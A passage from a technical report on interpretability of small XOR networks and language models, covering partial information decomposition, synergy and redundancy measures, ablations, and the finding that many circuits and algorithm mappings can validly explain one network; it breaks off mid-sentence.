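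Trained networks rarely contain exact copies of a hidden unit. The units that cluster in Brutzkus and Globerson's networks start with different random weights, and training never quite removes the differences. A strict test for reducibility would therefore probably find nothing to merge among the 100 hidden units, even though their weight vectors point in only about four directions.

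## Information measures applied to XOR networks

Units can have related functions even when their weights are very different, so researchers also compare units by how much information their activations carry about the answer. Information theory measures this in bits and does not require removing anything from the network.

### Mutual information

The *entropy* of a variable $T$ measures how uncertain its value is:

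$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable that never changes has an entropy of 0. The *mutual information* between $T$ and another variable $X$ is the average drop in this uncertainty when you learn $X$:

$$I(T;X) = H(T) - H(T\mid X).$$

Let $T$ be the XOR of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with all four input pairs equally likely. $T$ equals 1 for half of the pairs, so its entropy is 1 bit. If you learn only $x_1$, $T$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true for $x_2$. Each input alone therefore gives 0 bits about $T$, while both together give 1 bit.

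The hidden units of Grosse's network are individually more informative. His "at least one" unit, which computes OR, is off only for (0, 0), so when it is off, XOR is certainly 0. It is on for the other three inputs, and XOR is 1 for two of them, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is $0.75 \times 0.918 = 0.689$ bits, so the OR unit gives 0.311 bits about XOR. The "both" unit, which computes AND, also gives 0.311 bits, because it is on only for (1, 1), where XOR is also 0. Together the two units give 1 bit, which is more than the sum of their separate contributions.

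These figures depend on how often each input occurs. If (1, 1) never occurred and the other three inputs were equally likely, XOR would be the same as OR, and each input alone would give 0.25 bits.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the information that two sources give about a target into four parts. *Unique* information comes from only one of the sources, so there is one such part for each. *Redundant* information is available from either source, and *synergistic* information only from both together. This *partial information decomposition* has to satisfy

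$$I(T;X_1) = R + U_1, \qquad I(T;X_2) = R + U_2,$$
$$I(T;X_1,X_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

There are three equations for four unknowns, so mutual information alone cannot determine the parts. It determines only the difference between synergy and redundancy,

$$S - R = I(T;X_1,X_2) - I(T;X_1) - I(T;X_2),$$

which is 1 bit for the two inputs of XOR and 0.377 bits for the OR and AND units. Researchers had long used this difference, called *interaction information*, as a measure of synergy. But a value of zero can mean that two sources have neither synergy nor redundancy, or that they have equal amounts of both. With three sources the measure becomes even harder to interpret. Williams and Beer show that it is 1 bit for the three inputs of three-bit parity, which are purely synergistic, and also 1 bit for three identical copies of the answer, which are purely redundant.

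To separate the parts, Williams and Beer define redundancy directly. For each possible answer $t$, they calculate how much each source reveals about that answer on average (its *specific information*), take the smaller amount, and average over the answers:

$$I_{\min} = \sum_t p(t)\,\min_i I(T{=}t;\,X_i).$$

When the answer is 1, the OR unit is always on, which raises the probability of 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of $\log_2(4/3) = 0.415$ bits. When the answer is 0, the OR unit is off half the time, which makes the answer certain, a gain of 1 bit. The other half of the time it is on, which lowers the probability of 0 from 1/2 to 1/3, a loss of 0.585 bits. The average for answer 0 is a gain of 0.208 bits.

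The AND unit has the same two values, 0.415 and 0.208 bits, so taking the smaller value between the units changes nothing. The average is 0.311 bits, which is all the information each unit gives separately, so all of it counts as redundant. Neither unit has any unique information, and the remaining 0.689 bits are synergistic. For the two raw inputs, all the specific information values are zero, so the whole bit is synergistic.

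### Redundant information without a backup

The OR and AND units have redundant information but cannot replace each other, since Grosse's network fails if either one is removed. The table compares them with pairs of units from the ReLU networks of the previous sections, using Williams and Beer's measure. In those networks, $h_1$ is the sum of the inputs, and $h_2$ turns on only for (1, 1).

| Pair of units | Each alone (bits) | Redundant | Synergistic | Does the network survive losing either one? |
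|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR and AND | 0.311 and 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.689 | no |
| Load-sharing copies of $h_2$ | 0.311 and 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 | no |
| Backup copies of $h_2$ | 0.311 and 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 | yes |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 1 and 0.311 | 0.311 | 0 | no |

All four pairs have the same redundancy, but only one consists of backups. The load-sharing copies and the backups have the same values in every column except the last, because the two pairs differ only in their outgoing weights and these measures use only activations. Informational redundancy therefore does not imply that one unit can take over from another.

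The decomposition is most misleading for the last pair. The unit $h_1$ is 1 for both mixed inputs and 0 or 2 for the others, so its activation determines the XOR output. The decomposition therefore assigns $h_1$ 0.689 bits of unique information, and $h_2$ adds no information that $h_1$ lacks. Yet without $h_2$ the network computes only OR, because a single threshold cannot pick out the middle value of $h_1$.

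An untrained unit can also carry the full bit of information about XOR. A sigmoid unit with weights of 1 and 2 has a different activation for each of the four inputs, so its exact activation determines the answer to XOR. The same is true of almost any random weights. The unit preserves the inputs but does not compute XOR from them. Mutual information measures what an unlimited decoder could work out from an activation, whereas a network's output unit can only add up activations and apply a threshold. A linear probe has the same restriction, so it would not decode XOR from $h_1$ alone.

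### What counts as the same information

A standard objection to Williams and Beer's measure, $I_{\min}$, is that it treats equal amounts of information as the same information. Suppose the target is the pair of results from two independent coin tosses, and each source shows one result. Each source gives 1 bit about every possible outcome, so $I_{\min}$ counts 1 bit as redundant, even though the sources show unrelated tosses. It counts another bit as synergistic, even though learning both results involves no interaction between them.

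Several later measures avoid this. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) describes one that rescales redundancy so that independent sources have none. In 2014, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure that defines a source's unique information as the least information about the target it adds to the other source, across all joint distributions that preserve each source's separate relationship to the target. This measure correctly gives each coin toss 1 bit of unique information.

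But it still gives the OR and AND units 0.311 bits of redundancy. The inverted AND unit has the same relationship to the answer as the OR unit. Each is off a quarter of the time, and the answer is then always 0. Taken separately, these relationships don't rule out that the two original units are exact opposites, in which case either would make the other unnecessary.

*Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) discusses a stricter measure, which counts information as redundant only if it comes from a variable that an observer could calculate with certainty from either source alone. No such variable exists for the OR and AND units. When the OR unit is on, for example, the AND unit may be on or off. Their redundancy is therefore zero, each has 0.311 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.377 bits. This fits the units' different roles better, but the measure is too strict for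 most trained networks, because redundancy can drop to zero if two otherwise identical units occasionally differ.

In *On the Structure of Information*, Gottwald and Braun (2024) drop the assumption that a source's unique information is a fixed amount. They ask which cases a source lets an observer tell apart with respect to the target. The OR unit separates (0, 0) from the rest, and the AND unit separates (1, 1) from the rest. The units share no distinction, so there is no redundancy. Their two distinctions together determine the answer, so there is no synergy either. Gottwald and Braun call the whole bit *complementary* information. Whichever unit we observe first contributes 0.311 bits, and the other then contributes 0.689.

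For the two raw inputs, their approach gives 1 bit of synergy, because neither input alone gives any information about the answer. The hidden layer in Grosse's network therefore turns a bit of synergistic information into a bit of complementary information. Under Williams and Beer's measure, however, synergy falls only from 1 bit to 0.689 bits. There is still no agreed definition, and recent papers such as *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) compare rival redundancy measures.

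### Synergy and dropout in trained networks

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) applied the decomposition to networks that had learned XOR. The networks had two hidden layers of ten ReLU units. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on COPY, the task of repeating the first input and ignoring the second. They trained ten networks per setting, each starting from different random weights.

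Proca and colleagues also varied *dropout*, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, using probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. It also reduced the redundant and synergistic information that COPY networks took from the two inputs, which they attribute to the networks discarding the irrelevant second input. The information that XOR networks took from the inputs stayed about the same, since XOR requires both.

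To test which units mattered, the researchers ranked the units in each layer by their average synergy with the other units in that layer. They then set units to zero one after another, starting with either the most or least synergistic. Removing the most synergistic units first did more damage, especially on XOR. Networks trained with dropout could lose more of their least synergistic units without harm. COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their units were gone, while XOR networks still deteriorated quickly when they lost synergistic units.

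These results support a link between synergy and importance, but they don't show that synergy makes a unit important. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for all four inputs carries no information, so it has no synergy with any other unit, and removing it changes nothing. Such units would rank at the bottom for synergy, but ranking units by their mutual information alone might separate useful from useless units just as well. The dropout result is similarly ambiguous. Training with missing units directly rewards a network for working without them, so it can produce both backups and redundant information, even though redundant information alone would not guarantee backups.

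The measured values also depend on how researchers group activations. Proca and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 5 into three bins. If the bins are equally wide, the values 0 and 1 of $h_1$ fall into the same bin, and its measured information about XOR drops from 1 bit to 0.311. Both values of $h_2$ also fall into that bin, so $h_2$ appears to carry no information. Doubling the incoming weights of $h_1$ and halving its outgoing weight would restore the full bit without changing what the network computes. Proca and colleagues chose the range to fit the activations they observed, and report consistent results with other settings, another estimator and a second redundancy measure.

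Another limitation is that Proca and colleagues mostly measured pairs of units, which can miss synergy among larger groups. In three-bit parity, any two inputs give 0 bits about the answer, so every pair has zero synergy, although all three together determine the answer. A full decomposition quickly becomes unmanageable, and Williams and Beer note that eight sources already require more than $5 \times 10^{22}$ terms. Proca and colleagues also compared the pairwise values with a measure that covers the whole layer at once, and found that the two responded similarly to dropout and task.

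The target in these calculations was the joint state of the next layer, not the answer to XOR. The synergy values therefore describe how units combine to determine the next layer's activations, whether or not those activations matter for the task.

In another experiment, simulated agents had to work out from the barriers around them whether a reward lay ahead or behind. The type of each barrier represented an input bit, and the position of the reward represented the answer. Synergy rose when agents moved from two-bit XOR to three-bit parity, even though they did not fully master the harder task. It did not rise significantly when they still had to compute two-bit XOR but had to walk further to the reward, so more training or a longer task was not enough to increase synergy.

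### The smallest set that predicts a feature

Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, avoid the problem of defining redundancy. They reject measures based on specific information because it is not additive, and ask how many units an observer has to look at to predict something. The *fragmentation* of a feature $Y$ is the size of the smallest set of units $A$ for which

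$$I(A;Y) \ge \theta H(Y),$$

where $\theta$ is the share of the uncertainty that the set has to remove. For perfect prediction, $\theta = 1$. XOR then has a fragmentation of 2 with respect to its inputs, and parity of $n$ bits has a fragmentation of $n$. With respect to the hidden units, XOR has a fragmentation of 2 in Grosse's network but only 1 in the ReLU network, because $h_1$ alone predicts the answer.

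Bohm and colleagues compare XOR to a *one-time pad*, an encryption method that XORs each message bit with a random key bit. Neither the encrypted bit nor the key bit alone gives any information about the message bit, but together they determine it. Similarly, two units may each have zero mutual information with a feature that they jointly determine.

This arrangement appeared in *Markov Brains*, networks of logic gates that change through simulated evolution. Nobody had trained these networks to compute XOR. They received one bit at a time and had to repeat the bits they had seen 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 steps earlier. After 40,000 generations, 100 of 250 evolutionary runs had produced a network that did this perfectly.

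In one of these networks, the output that repeated the oldest bit was the XOR of two of the eight memory units. One unit held $x_t \oplus x_{t+1}$, where $\oplus$ stands for XOR, and the other held $x_{t+1}$. Combining them gives

$$(x_t \oplus x_{t+1}) \oplus x_{t+1} = x_t,$$

because combining a bit with itself cancels it out. The network had encrypted a bit with its successor and later decrypted it, which is a roundabout way of delaying a signal. An experimenter who looked for the stored bit in one memory unit at a time would have found no trace of it in either of these two. Another perfect network spread the information for one output over three units, while the simplest kept each bit in a single unit.

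In a second task, catching or avoiding falling blocks, Bohm and colleagues counted the links along which information flowed in networks that performed perfectly. Networks with more of these links lost more performance when the researchers mutated them. This also held for recurrent neural networks, which have a fixed number of weights, so the effect cannot be due only to complex networks having more parts that a mutation can hit.

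A set of units that predicts a feature need not cause it. In one block-catching network, two sets of three nodes, with two nodes in common, each perfectly predicted the next state of a memory unit. Bohm and colleagues inspected the wiring but couldn't tell which set had produced the state, because both had connections that could have done so.

### Relay information and the effect of removing units

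Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, look for the hidden units that pass information from the input to the output, then compare the result with the effect of removing those units. They divide the hidden units into a set $Y_R$ and the rest, $Y_0$. The *relay information* of $Y_R$ is the information that the input, the output and $Y_R$ share, excluding whatever $Y_0$ already provides. If the network always answers correctly, this equals $I(T;\,Y_R \mid Y_0)$. In Grosse's network, each hidden unit has 0.689 bits of relay information. If two units are identical, each has zero relay information when taken alone.

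They tested the measure on two networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with 20 hidden units. One was an ordinary network trained on all ten digits together. The other was a control assembled from ten small networks, each with two hidden units and trained to detect a single digit, so they knew which of its units dealt with which digit.

Checking every subset of 20 units takes more than a million calculations and about 24 hours on the computer used. A *greedy* search, which repeatedly discards the unit that contributes least, takes 210 calculations and about 30 seconds. Fewer than 0.9% of all subsets had more information than the one it selected.

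Relay information predicted the effect of removing units fairly well in the control and less well in the ordinary network. In a regression that also took the number of removed units into account, it explained at least 75% of the variation in the control and at least 45% in the ordinary network. Hintze and Adami attribute the weaker match to information being spread over many units. Some units that appeared to relay information, including one in the control, were not essential.

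If two units are identical, the greedy search can discard either one without losing information, so which one it keeps is arbitrary and the result can be misleading. Hintze and Adami expect the search to fail more often in networks with a lot of redundancy, and suggest following every equally good choice, which takes much more computation.

Their definition also differs from the quantity they use to prove that the search works. The proof measures a unit's contribution as the information that would be missing from the remaining units. In the XOR network with $h_1$ and $h_2$, this is 0 bits for $h_2$, because the answer can be determined from $h_1$ alone. Under the definition, relay information falls by 0.311 bits when $h_2$ moves from $Y_R$ to $Y_0$. Only the second result suggests that $h_2$ does anything, but a copy of $h_2$ with no effect on the output would receive the same 0.311 bits.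 Neither measure can replace an ablation in this network.

### Language models

Recent studies apply information decomposition to much larger networks, but they define redundancy differently. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations, while *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses Bertschinger and colleagues' measure. For the two coin tosses, the first would give 1 bit of redundancy and the second 0 bits, so their results are hard to compare when components carry similar amounts of unrelated information.

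Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive experiments, in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They examined attention heads in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and *experts* in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Experts are subnetworks, and the model uses only a few of them for each word or word fragment (*token*). For each token in 100-token responses, they recorded the overall size of each head's or expert's output as a single number. For each pair of heads or experts, they measured how well the pair's joint activity at one token predicted its joint activity at the next, and how much of this information was synergistic at both tokens or redundant at both.

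Synergy was highest relative to redundancy in the middle layers of all these models, while redundancy dominated in the early and late layers. In another model, Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. In a separate test, adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads, and adding noise to the most redundant heads reduced it least. When the researchers trained only half of the heads in a small mathematics model by reinforcement learning, choosing the synergistic half gave the best results. With supervised training, the choice made no significant difference.

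However, the synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers, so these comparisons may partly reflect a head's layer rather than its synergy. A stronger control would compare high- and low-synergy heads from the same layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also acknowledge that the size of a head's output leaves out much of what the head encodes, and that they did not analyse the *multilayer perceptrons*, the parts of a language model that most resemble the hidden layers in this report's XOR networks. The target in their synergy calculation was the heads' own later activity, so the synergy values do not show that two heads jointly determine an answer, as the inputs of XOR do.

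*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examines groups of three attention heads in early layers of models including GPT-2 and BERT. It finds that the information shared by three heads is always less than the sum for the three pairs, and interprets this as redundancy. This agrees with the redundant early layers in the other study, but the difference shows only that redundancy outweighs synergy, so some synergy may still be present. In one model, nearly all pairs of heads had the same value, 6.215, which the paper attributes to uniform redundancy. However, 6.215 is also the natural logarithm of 500. If the calculation used 500 samples and each fell into its own bin, any two heads would get this value, even unrelated ones.

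## One small XOR network with thousands of valid explanations

Ablation scores and information measures describe single units or small groups. A full explanation of a network also includes the algorithm it runs and the units that carry out each step. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one such explanation per network passes the usual tests. They trained networks so small that a computer could check every candidate explanation. For one network that computes XOR, more than 45,000 passed.

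This network has two hidden layers of three units each and 18 connections. Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they looked for a part of the network that does the task and then worked out what its units compute. In the algorithm-first search, they started with a possible algorithm and looked for units that carry out its steps.

### From a circuit to its logic gates

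A circuit here is any set of units and connections that contains a path from the inputs to the output. Its *circuit error* is the share of test inputs on which it gives a different answer from the full network:

$$1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[S(x) = g(x)],$$

where $X$ is the set of test inputs, $S(x)$ is the circuit's answer, $g(x)$ is the network's answer, and the bracket counts as 1 when they agree. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit as a network of its own, with everything else removed, and called it perfect if its error was zero.

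Their program then tried to interpret every unit in a perfect circuit as a logic gate. It looked for a boundary that divides a unit's activations into low and high, treated these as 0 and 1, and identified a gate that produces them. It went through the layers in order, so each gate takes the 0s and 1s of earlier units as its inputs. When several boundaries or gates fitted, the program kept them all.

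In the ReLU network from the earlier sections, $y = h_1 - 2h_2$, the unit $h_1$ can be read as two different gates. Its activation is the number of inputs that are on, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. A boundary between 0 and 1 makes $h_1$ an OR gate, and a boundary between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. $h_2$ can only be AND, because it is on only for (1, 1). If $h_1$ were AND too, the two gates would always agree and no output gate could produce XOR from them. The program would therefore keep only the OR reading of $h_1$.

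Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network with two hidden layers. Each circuit could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

### From an algorithm to its units

The algorithm-first search relies on interchange interventions, which copy activations from a run on one input (the *source*) into a run on another (the *base*). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define them for algorithms as well as networks, so the experimenter can do the same with the matching step of the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base-source pairs for which the outputs agree. With the four inputs of XOR there are 16 pairs, so the score for a step $A$ and the units $V$ matched with it is

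$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = H_{A \leftarrow A(s)}(b)\big],$$

where $N$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. The subscripts mean that the units or the step take their values from $s$.

The table applies this to $h_1$ in the ReLU network for two candidate algorithms. One is "at least one, but not both", with $h_1$ matched to "at least one". The other is Bland's second strategy, "only $x_1$, or only $x_2$", with $h_1$ matched to "only $x_1$". Each cell lists the outputs for the sources (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), in that order.

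| Base | Network | "At least one, but not both" | "Only $x_1$, or only $x_2$" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

The first algorithm agrees with the network in all 16 cases and the second in 10, so their scores are 1 and 0.625. Four of the second algorithm's 10 agreements are guaranteed for any algorithm that computes XOR, because in those cases the base and the source are the same input.

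Several units can also represent one step of an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that decides whether the shapes are equal in both of two pairs or in neither, which is the XNOR of two comparisons. Four units in the first hidden layer represent one comparison, and another four represent the other. The units in the later hidden layers don't correspond to any step of the algorithm.

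Méloux and colleagues call a mapping between an algorithm's steps and a network's units perfect if every step scores 1. They tried two algorithms by hand on their XOR network and found perfect mappings for both, 159 in total after removing nested variants.

### The counts in other networks

Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches with different random starting weights and layer sizes. When they increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the program skipped circuits that contained 70% or more of the network's components. The medians leave out networks for which a search found nothing. The target gates apparently included AND, OR and "if A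 then B" as well as XOR.

Some increase was inevitable, because the number of possible explanations grows quickly as layers get wider. A network with two units per layer has 10 connections and 1,024 possible sets of them, while a network with five units per layer has 40 connections and about a trillion possible sets.

The first XOR network also had an unusually high number of perfect mappings, with 159 for two algorithms. Networks in a later batch averaged 9.86 perfect mappings, spread over an average of 2.70 algorithms.

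Some networks were trained on several gates at once, with three units in each hidden layer and a separate output for each gate. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change significantly from four to six. This fits the idea that many explanations come from spare capacity, since hidden layers of three units have less room for redundant parts when they must serve four outputs instead of one.

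Changing the training did not reduce the valid explanations to one. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Noise in the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with layers of 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 units, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They isolated the last four layers, fed them the activations that the digits produced, and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Each one can be extended to a perfect circuit for the whole network by keeping everything before it intact.

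This shows that a large network can have many perfect circuits, but the test was easy. Zeros and ones look very different, and the two layers of 128 units may already have separated them. The small layers would then only have to pass on the answer, which they could do along many routes. Other researchers have since asked the same question about groups of neurons in language models.

### Copies and isolated circuits

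A perfect circuit can do the task alone, but the intact network may do it differently. Two networks from the section on extra hidden units show this. Both have $h_1$ and two copies of $h_2$. With output weights of −2 and −2, the copies are backups for each other. With −1 and −1, each does half the work. The table counts circuits as sets of hidden units, along with the places where the step "both inputs are on" has a perfect interchange score.

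| Network | Perfect circuits | Perfect places for "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Backup copies | 3 | 1 |
| Load-sharing copies | 1 | 3 |

With backups, a circuit can use the first copy of $h_1$, the second copy or the two together, so there are three perfect circuits. But an interchange intervention on one copy cannot switch "both" off, because the other copy still suppresses the output. Each copy alone therefore scores 13 out of 16 under this intervention, and only the pair scores perfectly.

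The result is reversed when the copies share the load. A circuit needs both copies to work, so only the whole network is a perfect circuit. But changing one copy can switch the output in either direction, so the first copy, the second copy and the pair all have perfect scores for controlling the output.

Neither search is consistently stricter than the other. In both networks, three explanations passed one of the tests, although the algorithm was always the same. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. That is too strong when the units are copies, because "the first copy detects (1, 1)" and "the second copy detects (1, 1)" are both true. They conflict only if each is read as naming the only detector.

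Circuits can also differ in parts that do nothing. A connection that never affects the answer can be included in or left out of any perfect circuit, so under this definition each such connection doubles the number of perfect circuits, and ten of them would turn one circuit into 1,024.

In a network with two hidden layers, removing a first-layer unit to isolate a circuit changes the sums that the second layer receives, possibly to values that never occur in the intact network. The isolated circuit may then compute XOR in a way that the full network never uses. Circuit error cannot detect this because it compares only the final answers.

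### Gates that differ only in name

For a second XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues found 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings. They list all 24 readings of one circuit, which has two units in each hidden layer. These 24 readings are much more alike than one would expect from their number.

In eight of the readings, the second-layer units always have opposite values, so the output gate only receives (0, 1) or (1, 0). It must output 1 for (0, 1) and 0 for (1, 0). Four gates do that, and they differ only in their outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which never occur. The eight readings form two sets of four, and the readings within each set differ only in the output gate, but the program counted all eight as separate explanations.

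The other readings contain the same kind of repetition. If we merge readings that place every boundary between the same activations, only six of the 24 remain. In all six, the first layer computes "not both" and "neither", and at least one second-layer unit already gives XOR or its negation. The six differ in which first-layer unit is "not both" and which is "neither", and in where they divide the second layer's activations. They are all versions of Bland's first strategy, in which the hidden units single out (0, 0) and (1, 1).

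The disagreement about the first layer comes from its units' graded activations, which let each unit, like $h_1$, be one gate or another depending on where the boundary lies. Méloux and colleagues chose this circuit as an illustration because it has few readings, so the reduction from 24 to six may not be typical. Their method also misses some explanations because it never assigns one gate to a group of units.

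### Repetition among the algorithms

The program listed 56 formulas for XOR that could fit into three layers, assuming that each unit computes AND, OR or a copy of an input, with negations allowed. Four of these formulas had perfect mappings in the second network, 12 in total. But the four formulas form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair are rewrites of each other. "Not both, and at least one" means the same as "not (both or neither)", and the listed mappings put the matching steps in the same units. Counting each pair once leaves six mappings.

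Two of the listed results also contradict each other. One mapping of the formula "not (both or neither)" places "neither" in a first-layer unit, $U$. A longer formula, "not ((both or neither) or neither)", contains "neither" twice, and its mappings place one copy in $U$ and the other in a different unit. Suppose we run the network on (0, 0) but give $U$ its activation from (1, 0). Under the short formula, no term inside the "not" is true any more, so the output should be 1. Under the long formula, the other copy of "neither" is still true, so the output should be 0.

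The network can give only one answer, so under the published definition these two mappings cannot both be perfect. Either the program used a different test or the table contains a mistake, so the reported mapping counts may be too high.

The main conclusion does not depend on these numbers. The networks with copied units are enough to prove that a network can have more than one perfect circuit and more than one perfect mapping. The large counts do not show that one small network has thousands of different algorithms. Most of the examples that Méloux and colleagues print in full are the same algorithm with different names for its gates or different copies of its units.

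### Usefulness and simplicity

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies to their result, including the view that an explanation only has to be useful, for example in predicting or controlling what the network does. They point to a dispute about interventions that may activate "dormant" pathways, which a network does not normally use. Defenders of the disputed method replied that its explanations still predicted the model's behaviour and let people manipulate it.

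Whether this reply works depends on what the explanation is for. In the network with backups, the circuit made of $h_1$ and one copy correctly predicts the answer to every input. But someone who used this circuit to try to disable the detection of (1, 1) would remove only one copy and see no change. An explanation that includes both copies is better for that purpose.

Another reply is to prefer the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues object that one extra unit is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation, and they report that choosing by simplicity did not leave a single explanation in their experiments. When a network has a backup copy, two circuits tie for smallest, and choosing either would hide the other copy, which someone studying redundancy wants to find.

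### Stricter tests

A third reply is to require more than a perfect interchange score. *Causal abstraction* is a relation between a detailed model, such as a network, and a simpler one, such as an algorithm. It holds if intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then applying it to the algorithm. The intermediate steps must match, as well as the output. Geiger and colleagues treat the interchange score as a special, graded case that compares only outputs.

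Méloux and colleagues think the full theory could help because it requires an explanation to account for every state of the network. Geiger and colleagues' version is less strict because it lets an algorithm "forget" units that match none of its steps. When two copies share the load, either one alone would still count as the place for "both" under that version. Under a rule against leaving out any unit that affects the output, only the pair would count. The rule Méloux and colleagues want therefore does more here to ensure a single explanation than the published theory does.

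Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, criticise the interchange score for not directly checking whether a network's internal states match the steps of the explanation. They propose four requirements, each of which has to hold for nearly all inputs:

- After any number of steps, the explanation and the network have reached matching states.
- Each step, starting from the network's own previous state, leads to the right next state.
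- The network still gives the same output if the explanation replaces all of its layers up to some point.
- The network still gives the same output if the explanation replaces any single layer.

The requirements that cover several steps catch small errors that add up. To replace part of a network, the experimenter also has to choose an activation for each symbol, which would test some of the loose readings of units as gates. If we call a graded unit "not both", one fixed activation has to stand for "true", whether the input is (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0). If the network relies on the unit's activation differing between those inputs, the replacement changes the network's output and the reading fails.

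These requirements would not remove all the duplicates. They are tested only on states that real inputs produce, so gates that differ only on combinations that never occur would still pass. Interchange interventions can create such combinations, so the two kinds of test work better together than separately. Palumbo and colleagues applied their requirements to a network that does modular addition and to one that decides whether small logical formulas can be true. They consider the requirements a minimum that may not be enough in every case.

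### Many circuits in language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that very different circuits can carry out the same computation. It tests five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture of all four.

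The search program removed a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changed the output. Three runs in each of the five conditions gave 75 circuits. In the smallest model, two circuits from the same band shared about 80% of their combined connections. In the largest model, they shared only 39%, even though the task was the same. Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less, so most of the variation was not due to word frequency.

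The circuits nevertheless performed alike. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Adding connections found in only one band to those common to all conditions raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band where they were found. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, circuits again differed in structure but worked across bands.

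The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide such differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues first kept only the connections that all five conditions shared, and accuracy was 12% to 62%, depending on the model. When they kept every outgoing connection of the same components, accuracy was 51% to 99%. The higher scores included the work of connections that the search had removed from the circuits.

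Success across bands does not prove that the circuits use the same algorithm. All 85 perfect circuits in the first XOR network give the same four answers, so this test would put them in one group even if some used Bland's first strategy and others his second. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method can detect real differences by training small models to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The circuits for the two rules had little in common, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. But the two rules require different answers to the same prompt, so this check does not show that the method can distinguish two ways of computing the same answer.

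They also exchanged activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and exchanges within a band worked equally well. But the exchanges worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the activations may already contain the answer. Exchanges would also work between two different computations that end by storing the answer in the same form.

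The components are better evidence for a common mechanism. Language models often copy text with *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. In the largest model, all 25 heads with this attention pattern belonged to the part shared by all conditions.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons circuits may vary. The search may be unstable, several small circuits may be adequate, or the model may contain independent routes to the answer. Their results support the first two but do not establish the third. Establishing it would require removing several of the circuits and measuring whether the others can still do the task.

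## Testing every subset of units, from parity networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues looked for complete explanations, with a logic gate for every unit. A simpler test identifies only which sets of units carry the answer. Since $n$ units form $2^n$ sets, a computer can quickly check all 64 sets of six units. But GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, which form more than $10^{43}$ sets. In language models, researchers therefore have to pick a few candidates first and test the subsets of those.

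### Thirty networks that compute a running XOR

*Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint (a paper released before peer review) by He, Wu and colleagues, applies this test to running parity. The network receives one bit at a time and reports after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. If $x_t$ is the new bit and $p_t$ the parity up to that point, then

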